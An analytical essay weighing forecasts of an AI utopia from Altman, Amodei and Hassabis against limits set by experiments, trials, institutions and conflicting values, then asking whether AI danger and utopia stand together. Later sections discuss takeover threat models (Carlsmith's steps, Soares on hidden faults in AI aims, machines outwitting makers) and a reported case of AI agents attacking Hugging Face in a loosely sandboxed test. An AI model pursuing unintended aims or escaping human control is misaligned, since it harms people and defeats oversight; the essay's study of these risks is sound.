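Sam Altman published *The Intelligence Age* on his website on 23 September 2024. He expected "astounding triumphs" to become commonplace eventually, and Capital Brief quotes his examples: fixing the climate, establishing a space colony and discovering all of physics. He also wrote that everyone's life could become better than anyone's is now. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) quotes this line in a study of how such visions give AI companies authority. But Altman warned that this would "not be an entirely positive story", as Axios reports in *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024).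 He expected AI to disrupt jobs, and he feared that if it stayed scarce, people would fight wars over it and the rich would get most of the benefit.

Altman's later essays follow the same pattern. In *Three Observations*, Altman (2025) wrote that people can now imagine a world where "we cure all diseases". Four months later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that with abundant intelligence and energy people could in theory have anything else. He added a further, very large condition in brackets, "good governance". In April 2026 he wrote in *Our principles* that the future "won't be all bad or all good".

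Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. After an interview in April 2025, CBS News reported that he thought the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade, and that AI could lead to "radical abundance", the end of scarcity. VentureBeat quoted a more tentative statement from him: "one day maybe we can cure all disease".

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, gives the most detailed forecast. He guesses that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. Doctors could then prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cure most mental illness and cut cancer by 95 per cent or more, and people might live to 150. He expects some rare cancers to persist, along with bacteria that evolve resistance in hospitals. "It won't be a perfect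 world," he writes, and he doesn't expect poor countries to catch up fully in the first few years.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposes that people have built superintelligence safely, governed it well and made good use of the wealth it brings. He then asks what would give life meaning in a "solved world" where nobody needs to work. He isn't predicting such a world, and he assumes much of what claim 2 puts in doubt.

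Hardly anyone of note predicts a world with no serious harm. The inventor Ray Kurzweil comes fairly close in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he expects technology to reverse ageing and illness and end pollution, hunger and poverty. The philosopher David Pearce goes further in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), arguing that people will eventually abolish suffering in all sentient life, including wild animals, though mainly through genetic engineering rather than a superintelligence.

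Claim 2 is easier to defend than it first appears, because it denies the possibility of a harm-free world, which Altman, Amodei and Hassabis don't promise. They promise a world with far less harm, which could happen even if Claim 2 is true.

### What more intelligence cannot speed up

Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone on a task for weeks. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He rejects both the idea that such a system would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

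To estimate the effect, Amodei borrows a method from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so if it runs out of planes, more pilots don't help. Likewise, the benefit of extra intelligence depends on what else is in short supply. He lists five things that could hold progress back.

| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | Could more intelligence loosen the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for earlier results | Partly, by finding faster kinds of experiment |
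| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them | Partly, by building better instruments |
| Intrinsic complexity | Three bodies that attract one another can move chaotically | Very little |
| Constraints from humans | Regulation and misplaced fears have held back nuclear power | Partly, within ethical limits |
| Physical laws | Nothing can travel faster than light | No |

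The limit that chaos puts on prediction is hard to overcome because small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, a forecaster needs starting measurements about 1,000 times as precise to predict ten days further ahead.

Some of Amodei's forecasts go beyond the trends he cites for them. He notes that death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2 per cent a year. At that pace, 13 per cent of today's rate would remain after a century, and a 95 per cent fall would take nearly 150 years. Amodei also hopes for drugs that destroy cancers before they grow. These might do better than the trend, but the forecast would then depend on them.

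The forecast about lifespan has a similar problem. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, but much of that rise came from saving children, and medicine can't repeat it where nearly all children already survive. Amodei acknowledges where the rise came from, but still describes another doubling as "on trend". Even a cure for cancer would add only about three years to the average life, because most of the people it saved would be old and would soon die of something else. Doubling life expectancy to 150 would require slowing ageing itself. Amodei points to drugs that extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent, but rats live for only about three years, and the same experiment in people would take decades.

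### Experiments and delay

Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. In his essay on The Technium, he argues that no machine could discover how cells age just by reading all the existing research and thinking about it. Scientists need new experiments, which often give contradictory results and lead to more experiments. Simulations help pick out promising ideas, but they run faster than a real cell only because they leave something out. Researchers must then check the results against real cells, whose processes they can't speed up.

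A superintelligence that designed Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine instantly would have saved only two days. Moderna settled the design on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, after a trial with about 30,000 volunteers.

Amodei replies that experiments are not always what delays a discovery. His main example is CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system. Scientists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. He thinks scientists have missed hundreds of such discoveries because no one has made the connection, and that AI could find them at least ten times as fast.

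The history of CRISPR only partly supports him. Biologists first showed experimentally in 2007 that the system protects bacteria from viruses, and they identified an essential piece of its machinery in 2011. A genius in 1990 might have guessed what CRISPR was for, but could not have known how to build the gene-editing tool. Kelly and Amodei also disagree less than the word "thinkism" suggests. Kelly accepts that AI will make discovery significantly faster, and Amodei agrees that the world won't change overnight.

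To illustrate how much the delay matters, suppose scientists take 4 years to discover a drug and 8 years to test it in people.

| | Discovery | Trials | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years | – |
| Instant discovery | 0 | 8 years | 8 years | 1.5 times |
| Trials half as long | 4 years | 4 years | 8 years | 1.5 times |
| Both | 0 | 4 years | 4 years | 3 times |
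| Instant discovery and one year of trials | 0 | 1 year | 1 year | 12 times |

Halving the length of the trials would help as much as making discovery instant. Hassabis believes that computer simulation could make drug discovery "1,000 times more efficient", according to Fortune (2026). If that meant discovery would be 1,000 times faster, the total in this example would still be just over 8 years. He also told CBS News that designing a drug takes 10 years on average and that AI might reduce this to months or weeks. But the usual estimate of 10 years or more includes the trials, which better design alone would not remove.

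A delay doesn't limit how many drugs eventually reach patients. If AI found ten times as many good drugs, ten times as many could reach patients after 8 years, as long as there were enough volunteers and doctors for the trials. Delays add up only when one project needs the results of another. With instant discovery and 8-year trials, three projects that each depended on the one before would take 24 years. This is why Amodei thinks AI could achieve a century of progress in ten years but is very sceptical that it could do so in one.

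### How AI might shorten trials

Amodei blames some of the slowness of trials on bureaucracy, but more of it on weak drugs. The average cancer drug adds only a few months of life, and researchers need a large trial to tell such a small benefit from chance. For a common kind of trial that compares two groups, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

n = 16 / d²,

where d is the benefit of the drug divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients differ from one another. If d is 0.2, each group needs about 400 patients. If d is 0.8, each needs only 25. A drug that works four times as well therefore needs a sixteenth as many patients, and doctors can recruit them much sooner.

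Small trials have a cost, though, because however well a drug works, they are likely to miss its rare side effects.

Trials of drugs for slow diseases also take a long time because researchers have to wait for the disease to progress. They can avoid the wait if they find an early sign that reliably predicts the later result, and Amodei thinks a sign of this kind may be the most important thing missing from research on ageing. But a drug can improve a sign without helping the patient. In the 1980s doctors gave some survivors of heart attacks drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, since irregular heartbeats often come before sudden death. When researchers tested two of these drugs in a large trial, the drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, but 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. A superintelligence might find better signs, but somebody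 would have to follow patients for years to confirm that they were better.

### Drugs that AI helped to design

AI-designed drugs have begun to show results in patients. Insilico Medicine used AI to design rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and often kills within five years. AI also identified the protein that the drug blocks. In 2025 Zuojun Xu and colleagues reported a trial in 71 patients. After 12 weeks, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but the groups were small and their uncertainty ranges overlapped. The trial mainly tested safety, and it was too short to show whether patients live longer.

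Other results have been mixed. In December 2025 the drug company Takeda reported that its psoriasis pill, zasocitinib, had succeeded in two large trials. Its inventors relied heavily on physics simulations as well as machine learning, so people disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug. Earlier that year Recursion, a company that uses AI to find treatments, abandoned a drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels because longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit.

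In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed how drugs discovered by AI had done in clinical trials. The drugs passed the first phase, which mainly tests safety, 80 to 90 per cent of the time, far above the industry average. They passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, about 40 per cent of the time, no better than average, though only a few drugs had got that far. AI seems to help chemists make safe molecules more than it helps biologists choose the right target.

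The second problem matters more. An industry study of trials from 2011 to 2020 found that 52 per cent of drugs passed the first phase, 29 per cent of those passed the second, and 58 per cent of those passed the third. Regulators approved 91 per cent of the rest, so about 8 per cent of drugs that entered trials reached patients. If the first-phase pass rate rose to 85 per cent and the other rates stayed the same, about 13 per cent would reach patients, which would be a useful gain but would still leave about seven in eight drugs failing.

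Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that Hassabis founded, had not started human trials by November 2026. Hassabis had hoped to start them by the end of 2025, and in February 2026 Fortune reported that the company was hoping for the end of 2026. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced five billion dollars in new funding on 17 November, it reported positive results from laboratory and animal work and said its first drugs were heading towards trials. In December, according to a summary in Newsroom America, Amodei was still promising cures within a decade, while Chris Boshoff of the drug company Pfizer said AI was spreading quietly through drug development but not revolutionising it overnight.

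None of these drugs came from a superintelligence, so their record can't refute Amodei's forecast. But it shows that in medicine, AI has so far sped up the early work more than the trials that follow.

### Remedies that people already have

Many harms continue even though people know how to prevent them. Doctors have had a measles vaccine since the 1960s, but the World Health Organization estimates that measles killed about 95,000 people in 2024, mostly young children. Tuberculosis, which doctors have been able to cure since the 1950s, killed about 1.2 million people that year. Doctors have had a polio vaccine since 1955, yet the wild virus paralysed 12 people in 2023 and 99 in 2024, all in Afghanistan and Pakistan, where fighting and distrust keep vaccinators away from some children.

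Organisation alone can nearly end a disease. Guinea worm disease has no vaccine and no drug that cures it, but cases fell from about 3.5 million a year in the mid-1980s to 15 in 2024. Health workers did this with cloth filters for drinking water, education and persistent searches for new cases. Without such organisation, even a good vaccine can fail to end a disease.

Amodei thinks AI could help here as well. It could plan campaigns better and invent remedies that are easier to deliver, such as a single-dose malaria vaccine. But he expects only about half of AI's health benefits to reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He worries about corruption and about people refusing treatments that would help them. He thinks it would be wrong to force them, so some preventable illness would remain even if everything else went well.

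He is less confident about poverty than about disease. His "dream scenario" is economic growth of 20 per cent a year in poor countries, which he calculates would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years. Income per person is about 2,000 dollars in sub-Saharan Africa and about 13,000 in China, so catching up would take a little over ten years if the population stayed the same, and about twelve if it kept growing by about 2.5 per cent a year. The East Asian economies he cites as a precedent grew about half as fast.

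### Do institutions set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that how fast AI affects the world will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of it automating AI research, but they don't assume that this must lead to superintelligence. They want governments to reform institutions, and they consider society's ability to withstand shocks the most neglected defence against the risks of AI.

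The history of electricity supports their argument. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Owners who bought a motor often put it where the steam engine had been. The large productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their factories around many small motors. The economist Paul David described this history in 1990 to explain why computers had not yet made offices much more productive.

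AI may spread faster than motors did, since software doesn't need a new building and AI agents might do some of the reorganising themselves. Amodei expects intelligence to provide more and more ways around the other limits, while Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect those limits to continue to determine the pace of change. In 2026, researchers reported three randomised trials of AI tutors, which provide some early evidence from schools.

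| Trial | How students got the tutor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Teachers led eight weeks of lessons with Google's Gemini | Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
| Tennessee, 18 middle schools | The learning website Khan Academy offered an AI tutor | Small gains, similar to those without the AI tutor |
| A US university, 30 instructors | Some sections of a course had access to a tutor | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

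An average student who gained 0.26 standard deviations would move ahead of about 60 per cent of the original group, while one who fell by 0.37 would be ahead of only about 36 per cent. Google DeepMind reported the Sierra Leone trial in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* and equates the gain with more than a year of typical progress there. The company was testing its own product. The strongest students gained most, so the tutor may have widened the gap between students. Oreopoulos and Low found in *One Click Away* that students in Tennessee seldom used the tutor. Liu and colleagues reported the university's result in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*.

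The trials differed in the students' ages, the tutors and what the researchers measured, so they can't show that teachers made the difference. They do show that giving students a capable tutor isn't enough to make them learn more. A better tutor might have helped in the university course, but in Tennessee it would first have had to get students to use it.

### Problems that nobody can solve alone

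A more basic objection appears in *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* by the philosopher Tanya de Villiers-Botha, whose Stellenbosch University page lists the final version as a chapter in a 2025 Springer book. She finds very little explanation of how superhuman abilities would solve the world's largest problems. In her view, people assume that a machine with more creativity, wisdom and social skill would find solutions, and they treat great intelligence as close to omnipotence.

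This criticism is fair to Altman, who gives few details, but less fair to Amodei, who explains step by step how better research tools could lead to cures. Asking for the solution in advance would also be unreasonable. Nobody could have described the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a seventeenth-century claim about whole numbers, before Andrew Wiles found it in the 1990s. But mathematicians already agreed on what would count as a proof, and there is no such agreement on what an acceptable end to poverty or war would look like.

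Problems that require cooperation are difficult even when everyone knows the answer. Suppose each of ten countries can cut its pollution at a cost of 3, and each cut is worth 1 to every country. If all ten act, each gains 10 − 3 = 7. But a country's own cut costs it 3 and brings it only 1, so every country does better by leaving the cuts to the others. Even if a superintelligence explained this to them, the countries would still have the same reason not to act.

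A superintelligence could, however, lower the cost of cutting pollution. If it invented a way to do so at a cost of 0.5, each country would gain by acting alone, and no treaty would be necessary. Something similar has happened with solar power, which became about 90 per cent cheaper between 2010 and 2023 and is now often the cheapest new source of electricity. Amodei's hopes for the climate depend on similar inventions.

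War is harder to deal with this way, because the two sides want opposite things. There is still some reason for hope. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in 1995 that war destroys things both sides value, so there is usually a settlement both would prefer to fighting. Suppose two countries dispute land worth 100, a war would do 20 worth of damage to each, and each has an even chance of winning all the land. Each can expect 50 − 20 = 30 from a war, so both would be better off with any division that gives each more than 30. But if both believe they have an 80 per cent chance of winning, each expects 80 − 20 = 60, and no division of 100 can give both that much.

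An AI that both sides trusted could correct such mistakes, and perhaps check that they were keeping an agreement. But both sides would have reasons to distrust it, since each gains by hiding its weapons and bluffing about its strength, and neither would rely on a machine its rival had built.

Amodei sees "no strong reason" to believe that AI will favour peace and democracy in the way he expects it to favour health. AI can help both sides of a conflict, and it may be especially useful for propaganda and surveillance. He proposes that democracies use AI to gain military superiority and then share the benefits of AI with countries that support them. This plan for winning a conflict could start one, because a rival that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to attack early. His ideas for improving democracy from within are vaguer, and he admits that they "may be unrealistically utopian".

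### Values that conflict

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument against utopia gives a reason to think that a superintelligence could not create a perfect society, even though it might be very good at finding answers. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), Berlin described three assumptions behind most Western ideas of utopia: every real question has one true answer, there is a reliable way to find it, and all the true answers fit together. He rejected the third because genuine values can conflict. People often can't have more liberty without giving up some equality, or more justice without giving up some mercy. He called the idea of a world where all good things exist together "conceptually incoherent".

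People can also disagree in a way that leaves no best choice. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, discovered how this happens. Suppose three equally large groups rank what a superintelligence should do first.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Longer lives | Less poverty | Restored nature |
| Group B | Less poverty | Restored nature | Longer lives |
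| Group C | Restored nature | Longer lives | Less poverty |

Two of three groups prefer longer lives to less poverty, two prefer less poverty to restored nature, and two prefer restored nature to longer lives. A majority would have preferred something else, whichever the machine did first.

An optimist can answer that a rich enough world could have all three. Many conflicts between values come from scarcity. Doctors who have one liver and two dying patients must choose whom to save, but they wouldn't have to if a laboratory could grow livers. People who disagree about how to live could also form separate communities, as the philosopher Robert Nozick suggested in 1974, although children don't choose the community they grow up in.

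But wealth would not remove every conflict. Much violence takes place at home, for example, and the surest way to stop it would be to watch every home, which many people would regard as a serious harm in itself.

Berlin's argument is also too weak to establish claim 2. Giving up one good thing for another is a loss, but not necessarily a serious harm. A world without cancer or hunger could still contain hard choices between justice and mercy. Berlin thought the first duty of a society is to avoid extremes of suffering, which is close to what Amodei hopes AI will help people do. Berlin's argument counts against a world without serious harm only when a conflict between values leads to serious harm whichever value people choose, as conflicts between freedom and safety sometimes do.

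### Would a superintelligence want to help?

All these hopes also require a machine that uses its abilities to benefit people, and if the orthogonality thesis is right, intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Leonard Dung considers the opposite view, that someone better at reasoning and learning should, other things being equal, be better at moral reasoning too. As evidence for this view, he mentions Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis.

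That evidence is weak. Many of the scientists who opposed the Nazis were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, which gave them reasons unrelated to intelligence. Two German Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were enthusiastic Nazis. At the Wannsee conference of 1942, where officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews, eight of the fifteen participants had doctorates. Dung ultimately rejects the view that a superintelligence must be moral, because a machine can be good at moral reasoning without having moral goals.

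Even an obedient superintelligence might be of limited use. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that people would find it difficult to give such a machine sensible instructions. Ending disease, for example, requires deciding what counts as a disease. Many deaf people do not regard deafness as one, and doctors disagree about whether ageing is. People could leave such decisions to the machine, but it would then be choosing for them what counts as harm. Otherwise, they would have to judge plans that might be too complicated for anyone to understand.

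## Do the danger and the utopia stand or fall together?

A machine with enough knowledge of biology to cure every disease could also create new ones. The hope of rescue and the fear of extinction therefore seem to depend on the same imagined power. Some critics argue that a machine too weak to save the world would also be too weak to destroy it, and conclude that people should give up both the hope and the fear.

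### One machine, two endings

In *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the text of a talk, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski describes belief in superintelligence as a religion. In his account, believers imagine a machine that, like God, knows everything and can do anything. They think it will be benevolent if its programmers were careful and the Devil if they weren't. Anyone who doubts that a machine could be all-powerful therefore has a reason to doubt both the utopia and the danger.

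Cegłowski's best examples are about how little intelligence can achieve by itself. Stephen Hawking could not have talked a reluctant cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat the emus that were troubling farmers. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence might be unable to trick two armies into fighting or persuade them to stop.

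The emus did worse later, when the authorities offered bounties instead. Hunters claimed more than 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934. More than a century earlier, hunters with guns and dogs had wiped out the small emus of King Island without planning to. Yet no government today could give every emu a life without hunger, disease or fear. Destroying something can take far less power than making it flourish, which contradicts an assumption of the symmetry argument.

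The programmer George Hotz (geohot) supports the symmetry with his experience of making hardware. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), he notes that a chip takes three months to make, a cheap shipment from China spends three weeks on a boat, and suppliers send the wrong parts. More intelligence would not make the boat go faster, so he concludes that no machine could take over the world just by producing text. These delays would hold up a programme of cures as well as a robot army. They would protect people much less from a machine whose only goal was to break things, because ruining a chip takes only a moment.

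Jerry Kaplan teaches a course on the social effects of AI at Stanford University. In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, he replaces "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" in the AI extinction argument and finds the result much more plausible. AI might help someone design a deadly virus, but it could also help design a vaccine, perhaps one that works against all such viruses. He thinks it could also help with asteroids, climate change and failing power grids.

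Kaplan's example favours the attacker. A virus spreads by itself, while health workers have to give a vaccine to one person at a time. Defenders also have to run trials, which attackers don't. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine quickly, but the disease killed more than 1.5 million people before American regulators authorised it. Defenders may do better in computer security because, as Kaplan points out, an AI that finds a flaw can probably help repair it.

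He also argues that computers have no goals of their own, so a machine that departs from its instructions simply has a bug. But a bug in a machine powerful enough to save humanity could be catastrophic.

### Ten conditions for a harm-free world

Rescue and ruin also differ in how many things have to go right. Suppose a harm-free world depends on ten conditions. For example, the machine must have the aims its makers intended, nobody must steal it, and its medicines must reach everyone. If the conditions are independent and each is 95 per cent likely, the chance that all ten hold is

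0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

Each condition is very likely to hold, but one failure is enough for some serious harm, so the chance of that harm is 40 per cent.

| Chance of each condition | Chance that all ten hold |
|---|---|
| 99% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 50% | 0.1% |

Real conditions are not independent. The chance that all ten hold would be 95 per cent if they always failed together, but only 50 per cent if no two ever did. A harm-free world also has to last. Even if the conditions were independent, the chance that all ten would hold afresh in each of ten decades would be about 0.6 per cent.

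Cegłowski gives a reason to doubt that each condition would be as likely as 95 per cent. In what he calls the argument from Slavic pessimism, he says that people can't even build a secure webcam, so they are unlikely to give a superintelligence the right values at the first attempt. He means this as an objection to the whole idea of superintelligence, but it counts mostly against the benevolent version, because gradient descent can produce a capable machine without careful design.

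Nate Soares argued on the podcast Clearer Thinking that more ability could expose a fault in a machine's aims. Someone who watched early humans eat honeycomb might have suspected that they had a sweet tooth, but this became obvious only when people were clever enough to make sweets with almost no nourishment. Similarly, an AI might seem to share its makers' aims until it can do things they never anticipated. If Soares is right, the abilities an AI would need to rescue people would also make a small mistake in its aims more dangerous.

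### Extinction needs many steps too

The ten-condition calculation shows that some harm is much more likely than none, but it is almost no help in estimating the risk of extinction. If one condition fails, the result might be that a corrupt ministry sells the medicines. Many other things would have to happen for everyone to die.

Cegłowski counts six premises in Bostrom's argument: thinking minds exist, brains are ordinary matter, minds much better than ours are possible, computers can still become much faster, an artificial mind would work at a computer's speed, and it would want to improve itself. He thinks most people will easily accept the first two, but he attacks the self-improvement premise at length. Even if he is right about that, human researchers could still make the improvements, only more slowly.

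Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step in a similar list in a 2021 report. He judged it 65 per cent likely that people would be able to build powerful AI agents by 2070, and 80 per cent likely that they would then have strong incentives to do so. He gave a 40 per cent chance that safe agents would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that people would still want to use. Multiplying these figures by his estimates for three further steps gave about a 5 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe, which he defined to include a permanent loss of human control. He later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

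A long list of steps can also make an event look less likely than it is. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. An even chance at each stage gave him about a 2 per cent chance overall, but he won. A candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than people thought, so his chances at the later ones are better than even. Likewise, a machine that had already outwitted its makers would be more likely to outwit everyone else. There may also be several routes to the same disaster, and a calculation for one route leaves out the others.

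Most technologies have led to neither utopia nor human extinction. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Michael Nielsen describes the recurring problem that deeper understanding gives people more power both to improve the world and to damage it. For example, the industrial process that turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia provides fertiliser for the food of roughly half the world's people. It also supplied Germany with explosives in the First World War, but it has neither ended hunger nor wiped out humanity.

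The economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research rejects the choice between AI saving us and AI ruining us. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as a collective system, and that separating AI from people makes it dangerous and unproductive. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence excludes collectives, so Weyl is using the term in a different sense.

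### Newport's combination

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, thinks the leading AI labs can't build superintelligence but are doing harm by trying. He published *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) on 10 September. The day before, by his account, several Anthropic employees had said online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years.

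Newport replies that nobody knows how to create such a machine, or even whether it is possible. If it is, he thinks developers are many key innovations away from it, and larger language models won't be nearly enough. The laboratories expect their models to work out the rest by programming better versions of themselves. Newport regards this as Good's old idea of an intelligence explosion, which lets people talk about the future without dealing with technical details. In an earlier essay, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he wrote that he would start worrying about tyrannosaur paddocks once someone convinced him that people were close to cloning dinosaurs.

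Newport's main example of harm is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. He writes that millions of programmers use AI agents with few problems, but that OpenAI gave its agents dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran them in a poorly sealed environment so that they would do well on a hacking test. He compares this to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. He thinks the company took these risks because it saw the test as a step towards superintelligence. He expects more "cyber mayhem" of this kind, but not extinction.

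He also thinks the harm is avoidable. The AI systems that play board games, predict protein shapes and drive cars have little to do with language models, so slowing OpenAI and Anthropic would not stop AI in general. Language models could also keep improving if companies concentrated on useful products and followed ordinary safety rules. He wants outside intervention because he doesn't believe the companies will reform themselves.

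Newport is right that danger doesn't depend on superintelligence. His explanation of the danger is less certain, since he mentions that OpenAI's planned share sale may also have pressured the company to do well in the test. A company with no interest in superintelligence might have taken the same risk for money.

His dismissal of self-improvement also looks weaker than it did in September. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams cites a November assessment by METR, which found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that AI itself probably caused most of the current acceleration. This is far from an explosion, but it has been measured. The lack of a theory of intelligence hasn't stopped AI developers so far either.

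### Five positions

People with the highest hopes for AI are often among those who fear it most. Amodei has high hopes for AI in medicine, but he now wants AI companies to coordinate and slow down, as Scott Alexander notes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). Pinker doubts both utopia and doom. He distinguishes AI safety from AI doom in his November essay, and he wrote in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people will never have a perfect world and that seeking one would be dangerous.

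| | Danger | Utopia | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone | People would first have to learn how to give a machine the aims they intend | Not a single scale, but machines could still surpass people by a huge margin |
| Amodei | Grave enough to justify slowing down | Far less disease, but not a perfect world | Very powerful, though data, experiments and people limit its effects |
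| Pinker | AI needs safety work, but forecasts of extinction are confused | No perfect world is possible | A mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Society is poorly prepared for shocks | AI will transform life, at a pace that institutions set | Abilities will keep growing, but may not lead to superintelligence |
| Newport | Reckless experiments cause real but limited harm | An imagined goal that makes companies careless | Nobody knows how to build a superintelligence |

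The position of Kapoor and colleagues is the hardest to classify. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to an earlier essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, attributes to them the view that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". That is an opponent's summary, and their November 2026 essay is more open to rapid progress.

The table partly supports the symmetry argument. Yudkowsky, Soares and Amodei expect machines to become enormously powerful and take both extremes seriously, while Pinker and Newport don't expect this and reject both. But the link holds only for the extremes, because Newport, like Kapoor and colleagues, worries about harms that could occur even if superintelligence proved impossible.

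### Who gains from the two visions

James O'Sullivan, who lectures on digital humanities at University College Cork, focuses more on who benefits from the belief that superintelligence will arrive than on whether it will. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in December 2025, he calls the prophecy "a strategy for power". A company can present itself as the only responsible guardian by warning of extinction, and can justify almost any spending as part of a race to save humanity. Meanwhile, people pay less attention to warehouse workers whose handheld devices time their movements, or to the poorly paid workers who watch violent videos so that AI can learn to filter them.

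O'Sullivan's best evidence is what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman because it doubted his candour. Employees who had joined a company with a mission to benefit humanity threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days. He concludes that companies set aside talk of saving humanity when it conflicts with their investors' interests.

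O'Sullivan also argues that governments now attend to speculative dangers, citing an American executive order that placed its strictest duties on the most powerful future models. But President Trump had revoked that order in January 2025, nearly eleven months before the essay appeared, so fear of superintelligence influenced governments less than O'Sullivan suggests.

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the word "superhuman" whether people use it in hope or in fear. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she argues that both uses belong to one ideology, which devalues human agency by treating a faster problem-solver as more than a person. At a conference in 2023, she asked Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who warns that people may lose control of AI, how a machine without empathy or conscious self-reflection could be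 superhuman. Vallor agrees with Bengio that unreliable AI in weapons and essential services is dangerous and needs better regulation. She mostly objects to how he describes the machines. But a machine could outperform people at hacking or strategy without feeling anything, and its lack of feeling would not make it less dangerous.

In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), Dejan Grba, an artist and researcher in Belgrade, applies a similar criticism to the academic study of existential risk. He argues that the field serves the AI industry whether or not its members intend to. Large companies say that only developers with strong internal controls should be licensed to build the most advanced AI, a rule that would keep out their smaller competitors. In Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), Matthew Petti similarly argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent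 and concentrating it in fewer hands.

Grba also shows that a definition can make the danger depend on the utopia. In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk to include anything that would permanently and drastically limit humanity's potential. Grba objects that this puts a fair and sustainable society that stopped developing technology in the same category as a nuclear holocaust. This is a good objection to Bostrom's definition, but it doesn't affect the narrower claim that AI might kill everyone, which would be terrible even if no utopia were possible.

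### Why a motive does not settle the question

In October 2026 Alexander replied to people who think AI companies invented the danger to raise their share prices or win favourable regulation, pointing out that experts outside the companies are worried too. A 2024 survey covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72 per cent wanted more priority for safety research. Other people have given up money to warn the public. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, risked about two million dollars in shares when he left OpenAI without promising not to criticise it.

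Alexander also shows that Amodei discussed the risk of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, Amodei worried publicly about an arms race between developers.

This is strong evidence that the warnings are sincere but weaker evidence that they are true, because expertise in building AI doesn't make the surveyed researchers good at predicting extinction. Researchers who worry about the subject may also have been more willing to answer. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the people giving the warnings believe what they say, but thinks this is no reason for anyone else to believe it. Alexander's reply also doesn't address O'Sullivan's claim that rich donors and companies helped the idea to spread, which could happen even if everyone who repeated it was honest.

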